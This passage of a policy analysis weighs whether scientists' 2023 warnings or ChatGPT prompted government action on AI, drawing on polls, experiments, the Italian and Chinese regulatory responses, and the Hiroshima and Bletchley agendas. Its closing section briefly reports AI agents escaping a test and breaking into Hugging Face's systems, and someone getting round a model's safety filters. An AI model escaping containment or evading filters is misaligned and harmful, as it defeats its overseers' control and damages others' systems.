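| August | AI Policy Institute | US voters | Whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |

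In its first poll, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". It did not mention that anyone opposed a pause. When YouGov later asked the question without this introduction, support was about 11 points lower, at 58 per cent. The names and the quotation may explain the drop, although the two polls were not a controlled experiment. The difference is modest evidence that the public found the signatories persuasive.

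People can also agree with a statement without having the issue in mind. In April more than half of Americans supported a pause, but only 12.3 per cent of the Observatory's respondents named AI when asked to come up with causes of extinction themselves. When the Observatory asked the same question in December 2022, 6.9 per cent named AI. That is an increase of 78 per cent, not the 178 per cent that the Observatory reported.

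This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measure of public concern about extinction, but it is weak. In a sample of 350, 12.3 per cent is about 43 people. ChatGPT was already public in December, and by April respondents could also have heard about GPT-4 and the pause letter. The Observatory suggests that news coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise. At least 80 per cent of respondents in each of its April surveys knew of ChatGPT, which fits that explanation but does not rule out the letter as a cause.

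All of these polls were American, so they are poor evidence of what voters in Britain or Japan thought, the voters Sunak and Fumio Kishida had most reason to worry about.

### What reading a warning does to opinion

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of ChatGPT, because researchers control who reads the warnings. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were and how serious they would be.

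Headlines about existential risk had a small but fairly consistent effect on people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, raising it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Even so, people in all groups thought immediate harms, such as bias, false information and job losses, were more likely than catastrophe.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, as critics of the warnings had argued, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

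The warnings of 2023 could therefore have made the public somewhat more worried about extinction without making it less worried about anything else. But the experiments took place between February and June 2024, when many people in the control group had probably already heard the warnings, so the effect of hearing them for the first time may have been larger. The effect may also have faded quickly without the experiments detecting it, since participants gave their ratings soon after reading.

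The Existential Risk Observatory ran simpler tests in April 2023, closer to the events. It asked people about extinction, showed them one of seven news items about the dangers of AI, and asked again. Between about 30 and 52 per cent gave AI a more prominent place in their second answers. The tests had no comparison group, and people who have just read an article on AI can easily guess which answer the researchers want, so these figures probably overstate the effect.

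A change in opinion need not lead to political pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign organisations, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. In their account, people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships or mental health. If that was also true in 2023, the extinction statement is unlikely to have made voters demand a summit. It is more likely to have reached ministers through their advisers or the newspapers.

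### Why the usual before-and-after method struggles

To estimate what one event did to attention, researchers often use an interrupted time series. They take a regular count, such as articles per week, fit a trend to the weeks before the event and extend it past the event. The gap between this forecast and the actual count is the estimated effect. A simple version is:

articles in week t = a + bt + cD + d(t − T)D

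Here a is the starting level, b is the normal weekly growth and T is the week of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. c is the jump at the event, and d is the change in weekly growth afterwards. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles in week 0 and five more each week, and the event comes in week 10. The forecast for week 12, based on the trend before the event, is 160 articles. If newspapers publish 220, the estimated effect that week is 60 articles.

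The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. These assumptions are reasonable for ChatGPT, which came out about 15 weeks before GPT-4, but not for the warnings. The pause letter made the news 15 days after GPT-4's release, so a weekly series has only two points for estimating the trend between the two events, and a monthly series puts both in March. The press began reporting on the British summit five days after the extinction statement, and from then on the coverage included the government's response.

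Attention also builds on itself. Techdirt's *2023*, an opinion piece about that year's "AI panic", describes coverage that snowballed into a competition for the most alarming headline. Suppose that 80 per cent of each week's extra coverage carries over into the next week. GPT-4 adds 100 articles in its first week, so 80 remain in the second and 64 in the third. The pause letter adds another 50 in the third week, for a total of 114. A researcher would credit the letter with 34 articles if they compared that week with the one before, or 114 if they compared it with the time before GPT-4. To find the true figure of 50, they would need to know how quickly attention fades.

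The warnings also drew coverage partly because ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument in response to the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then led to more concern about existential risk. If so, even a perfect estimate of the jump in attention after the pause letter would show only how much the letter added in 2023. It would not show how much attention the same letter would have attracted in a year without ChatGPT.

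Daily counts of articles about extinction would help, particularly if researchers separated those that cited one of the warnings from those that did not. Even then, a warning might have prompted an editor to run an article that did not cite it.

### From attention to a decision

Measuring exactly how much attention the warnings attracted would not show whether that attention led a head of government to act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, points to a similar gap in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. These concern individual readers and leave open how talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

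High attention to AI in the spring of 2023 does little to distinguish the four explanations for the initiatives. We would expect it whether ministers were responding to ChatGPT, scientists or companies, and officials with older plans would have found it a convenient time to revive them, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A sharp rise in attention specifically to extinction before Sunak's decision would be stronger evidence for the warnings, but none of these counts measures such a rise.

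The countries whose parliaments discussed AI most in 2023 did not always launch an international initiative. Australia ranked third and launched none of the three. Japan led the Hiroshima process because it held the G7 presidency, although it was not among the top three countries for parliamentary discussion.

Sunak noticed the coverage of the extinction statement, but he later said he had already decided to hold a summit. Press summaries or private polls that his staff saw before he decided could show whether earlier coverage had influenced them.

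Public support did not determine which measures governments chose. More Americans supported a pause than opposed it in every version of the question that YouGov and Rethink Priorities asked, but no government imposed one.

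## Warnings without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT without the warnings

Scientists had published warnings about AI years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in the spring of 2023 regulators in Italy and China acted on chatbots for reasons unrelated to extinction. Since nobody can rerun 2023 without the pause letter or without ChatGPT, these are the closest real cases to a year with only one of the two causes. But they also differ from the events behind the three initiatives in other ways, and some of the differences are large enough to invalidate the comparison.

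### Why people signed the pause letter

Without GPT-4, the pause letter would not have existed in that form, but its signatories might still have signed some other warning. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories about their motives. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons were wrong, but he expected the famous names to give the letter some public impact. Others wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, or to get regulators' attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said that a thousand signatures would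 make no difference but regulators would.

Everyone who replied thought that companies were developing AI too fast. They were largely complaining about the months since ChatGPT's release, when Microsoft added the technology to its search engine and Google declared a "Code Red". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan described companies in intense competition, each afraid that the winner would take everything. Hundreds of researchers probably would not have signed the same complaint in the summer of 2022. But some of their worries were older. Chuck Anderson of Colorado State University had been concerned for years that the press was misleading people about what AI could do.

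The sample is small, and about three quarters of the emails led to no contribution. The students also interviewed signatories after the letter had become famous, when it would have been easy to remember wanting publicity. The interviews are better evidence of what signatories wanted from this letter than of whether they would have signed a different one a year earlier.

Struckman and Kupiec write that the Future of Life Institute had collected hundreds of signatures "weeks before" it published the letter. GPT-4 had been out for only 15 days when the letter made the news. OpenAI's products came first whether the institute started collecting signatures before or after GPT-4's release. If it started before, the letter was a response to ChatGPT and the race that followed, and merely used GPT-4 as a convenient limit.

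Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio said recent progress had changed their minds. When he left Google, Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had cut their estimates for human-level AI from decades or centuries to years or decades.

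Neither man needed a popular product to notice that models were improving. A Google model that the public could not use at the time had also impressed Hinton by explaining jokes. He might therefore have become alarmed without ChatGPT, but far fewer newspapers would have had reason to report his alarm on the front page.

So the warnings of 2023 were largely a response to the new models, and the models influenced governments through them. When the warnings contributed to a decision, the models usually did too.

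In the interviews, the signatories talked about false information, fraud, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with the "clear and present danger". The concerns they raised are closer to the G7's list of topics at Hiroshima than to the agenda at Bletchley.

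### Two earlier warnings from the same organisation

The Future of Life Institute published warnings long before ChatGPT. In January 2015 it released an open letter on research priorities for AI, which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell signed. Two years later it published the Asilomar principles, named after the Californian conference centre where researchers had discussed them. Demis Hassabis and Bengio were among the signatories. One of the 23 principles was that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks from AI and try to reduce them.

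Neither text led to anything like the Bletchley summit. No government is known to have called an international meeting on extreme risks from AI within a year of either one. The White House considered such risks in a report of October 2016, 21 months after the open letter, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. The British House of Lords committee called the real risks "far more mundane" in its report, 15 months after Asilomar.

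Governments took other steps on AI in those years. In July 2017 China published a national AI plan. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) notes that the plan mostly encouraged AI development but also included a timetable for regulation up to 2030. In November 2017 governments began formal UN talks on autonomous weapons. The Asilomar signatories had asked countries to avoid an arms race in such weapons, but in December 2016, the month before the Asilomar conference, governments had already agreed to hold the talks.

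Eminent signatories do not seem to be enough to make governments act. The same institute got very little from governments in 2015 and 2017 with some of the same signatories, so if its third attempt did better, something else must have changed by 2023.

ChatGPT could explain that, but so could the message. The 2015 letter was mainly a request for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and it lacked the urgency of a demand for a halt. A minister could have agreed with all of it and responded only by funding a few grants.

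Expert opinion had also changed. In 2016 American officials said that most experts in industry thought general AI was at least decades away, so they had good reason to give it a low priority. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were publicly saying that it might come much sooner. A politician with no interest in chatbots could have found their warnings more persuasive than anything scientists had written in 2015. The comparison cannot separate the effect of a popular product from the effect of better evidence about the danger, because both arrived in the same few months.

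### The call for a ban in October 2025

The institute's call to prohibit superintelligence is a different sort of test. By October 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, but it was no longer new, and no product released that autumn had caused a shock comparable to ChatGPT's release.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what such a ban might look like. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 calculations, monitored those above 10^22 and tracked the specialised chips. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The admission carries some weight because campaigners would normally be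 glad to report signs of political will, but they wrote it too soon after the call to judge whether the call had any effect.

A year after the call, no government had adopted the ban. In the United States, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Congress had still not given anyone dedicated legal powers to stop a dangerous AI system, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

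This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. The 2025 signatories asked for a prohibition, and even in 2023 governments had refused a much smaller request, the six-month pause. If the 2023 warnings had any effect, it was on measures such as summits and testing institutes. Governments already had both by 2025, so a new warning could not prompt them to start. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement but did not sign the call for a ban, and the American government had also changed. Any of these differences could explain the weaker response, even if the lack of a new ChatGPT played no part.

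### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, one day after the pause letter made the news, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. Il Foglio (2023), an Italian newspaper, joked that nobody would have imagined such harmony between Elon Musk and Pasquale Stanzione, the authority's head, who had in effect granted the letter's request for a moratorium.

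The official reasons were different. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the authority opened an urgent investigation after months of media coverage of ChatGPT and a recent data breach. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) explains that on 20 March a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The authority found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training its models on the data, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people, and it treated all of these as breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

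The absence of the pause letter from these reasons proves little, because a privacy regulator can only enforce privacy law. Stanzione would have had to cite the GDPR even if the letter had deeply worried him.

The conditions for lifting the order are better evidence because they show what the authority wanted. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data and have errors corrected or deleted, ask users their age, and run an information campaign in the Italian media. It also had to find a different legal basis for training on users' data. None of the conditions limited how powerful OpenAI's next model could be. OpenAI brought the same chatbot back to Italy at the end of April.

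The letter might still have affected the date. Stanzione issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. But the breach ten days before the order explains the urgency at least as well. Il Foglio itself wrote that a clash between ChatGPT and European data law had been only a matter of time.

Europe's data protection authorities also formed a joint ChatGPT taskforce, which reported in May 2024. So ChatGPT could bring regulators from different countries together without any talk of extinction. But these regulators already shared a law and were used to working together, so the taskforce is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT alone would have brought heads of government to a summit.

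### China's second set of rules

China offers a better test of what ChatGPT changed, because its regulators had just finished rules on the same subject. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they signed a regulation on "deep synthesis", their term for content that AI generates or alters.

The deep synthesis rules already covered software that writes text. But according to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, officials had designed them mainly for deepfakes and had not foreseen how powerful or popular chatbots would become. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, decided it needed new rules and published a draft on 11 April 2023. Sheehan writes that it did so because chatbots like ChatGPT had suddenly become so popular, and that the draft covered almost the same ground as the earlier regulation, with more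 on text and training data.

The regulators also worked much faster. They had taken ten months to turn the draft on deep synthesis into a signed regulation, but they issued interim rules on generative AI in July, only about three months after the draft.

The draft's 21 articles, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), are mostly about content and data. Generated content had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and could not encourage people to subvert the state. It also had to be true and accurate, a requirement no chatbot could reliably meet. Companies had to respect copyright and privacy, prevent discrimination, collect users' real identities and submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The draft does not mention extinction or loss of control over AI.

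Chinese officials already knew of the idea that humans could lose control of AI. An expert committee connected to China's science ministry wrote in 2021 that humans should keep control over AI, and Sheehan says Chinese scholars and state media follow foreign debates closely. The internet regulator probably left such risks out because its job was to police what people read online.

The pause letter is unlikely to have caused the draft. The letter had been in the news for only 13 days when the draft came out, which is very little time to write 21 articles and get permission to publish them. The draft's demands also resemble earlier Chinese rules far more than they resemble the letter.

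China is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT was enough to make a government act quickly, at least one that was already regulating online content. Italy is weaker evidence for the same conclusion because of the date. But both governments acted at home, through authorities that already had the necessary powers. An international initiative needs a host, willing partners and a subject they can agree on. The Italian and Chinese cases make it more believable that the G7 would have discussed generative AI in 2023 without any scientists' warnings, but they are little help in judging whether Britain would have held a summit.

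### What the same governments discussed at Hiroshima and Bletchley

All seven G7 members also took part in the Bletchley summit. ChatGPT had come as the same shock to all of them, but the G7's initiative and the summit began with very different subjects.

| Document or meeting | Date (2023) | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders' communiqué | 20 May | Governance, copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation, responsible use |
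| G7 code of conduct | 30 October | Testing for many risks, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias and disinformation |
| Bletchley summit | 1–2 November | Misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, effects on society |

Before the summit, the British hosts chose to focus on two kinds of risk, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*. One was misuse, such as AI that helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems whose values people would want to match their own. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme* included a separate discussion of each, and one of sudden leaps in what models could do. It also included a discussion of effects on society, including bias and elections, so present harms were on the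 agenda too.

The UK government reported after the summit that participants agreed that misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability were particularly pressing. That agreement is not very informative, because the hosts had put those three subjects on the programme. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the summit with bringing long-term risks to the front of the discussion on AI safety.

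ChatGPT by itself cannot explain why the same governments started with copyright in May and were discussing loss of control in November. The warnings explain the difference better, because loss of control was one of the fears raised in the pause letter, and the extinction statement came out between the two meetings. This shift is the best reason to think that the warnings affected how governments framed the problem more than whether they acted. The G7 acted without adopting the scientists' framing, which Britain had at least partly adopted before it acted.

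Yet the pause letter and Hinton's warnings had also been in the news before the Hiroshima summit, and the leaders still left loss of control off their list. If those warnings influenced the agenda at Bletchley, they did so only because a government was willing to listen or because more time had passed.

The two meetings also had different hosts with different reasons for holding them. Japan's officials had spent years on AI principles, and digital ministers had done preparatory work for the G7. Sunak wanted the companies that build frontier models to attend. A British envoy said he had picked existential risk partly to avoid repeating the G7's work. If so, the Hiroshima meeting was one reason Bletchley focused on extreme risks, and comparing the two agendas makes the warnings look more influential than they were.

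Comparing the G7 in May with the G7 in October removes some of these differences. The members and the Japanese presidency stayed the same, but the risks the G7 named grew to include models that copy themselves and weapons. The extinction statement may have contributed to this, but so may Britain's preparations for Bletchley, or officials' ordinary work of expanding a one-sentence list into a detailed code.

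### The Mythos model and the appeals of 2026

In 2026 a powerful new model, a public appeal from people who build AI and new government measures again came within months of each other, according to dates given by Perez, a law professor. Anthropic developed the model, Mythos, and considered it too good at finding weaknesses in software to release to everyone.

From early April Anthropic shared Mythos with about fifty organisations that could use it to defend their systems. In an executive order published on 5 June, President Trump recognised the risks of the most capable AI models but declined to require licences for them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as the newest version of Mythos, with filters that diverted dangerous requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, after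 someone demonstrated a way round the filters. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. It restored public access worldwide on 1 July, after training a new filter.

The public appeals came later. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days afterwards, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement. They wanted countries to be able to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" together. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay with a similar message, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day.

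Neither appeal can have caused the June measures, because both came afterwards. People who remember AI staff sounding the alarm in 2026 and Washington then acting have the order wrong, as do those who credit the extinction statement with the Hiroshima process. Older warnings, including the call for a ban, could still have influenced officials in June. But the government publicly justified the measures by citing the way round the filters, and it disclosed no specific finding about national security.

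The staff appeal also looks like a mediator. Employees called for a slower pace days after learning that AI agents could escape from a test, just as scientists called for a pause soon after GPT-4 was released in 2023.

But Anthropic had warned officials in another way before June. By keeping Mythos from the public, it told them that it considered its own product dangerous, and it was running the programme for defenders with the government. This resembles Sunak's account of 2023, in which the heads of AI companies came to tell him that their technology was moving faster than expected. In both years, officials heard from the companies before acting. A warning that costs a company sales may also be more convincing than a signed statement.

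Several differences undermine the comparison. Mythos could find real weaknesses in existing software, a danger that security agencies already understood and could check for themselves, whereas ministers in 2023 had to rely on scientists' claims about systems that nobody had built. American officials also had other reasons to want to appear in control of a powerful technology, because AI had played a large part in the country's war with Iran and midterm elections were coming in November.

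The Commerce Department also used export controls to restrict foreigners' access, whereas Britain had invited foreign governments to discuss the risks together. Export controls were a power the department already had, much as the Italian authority had used existing privacy law. The June measures are therefore evidence that a capable model can prompt a government to act quickly, but not that it can produce an international initiative. The staff appeal did ask for such an initiative, but governments had had less than three months to answer it when Perez finished his paper on 4 October.
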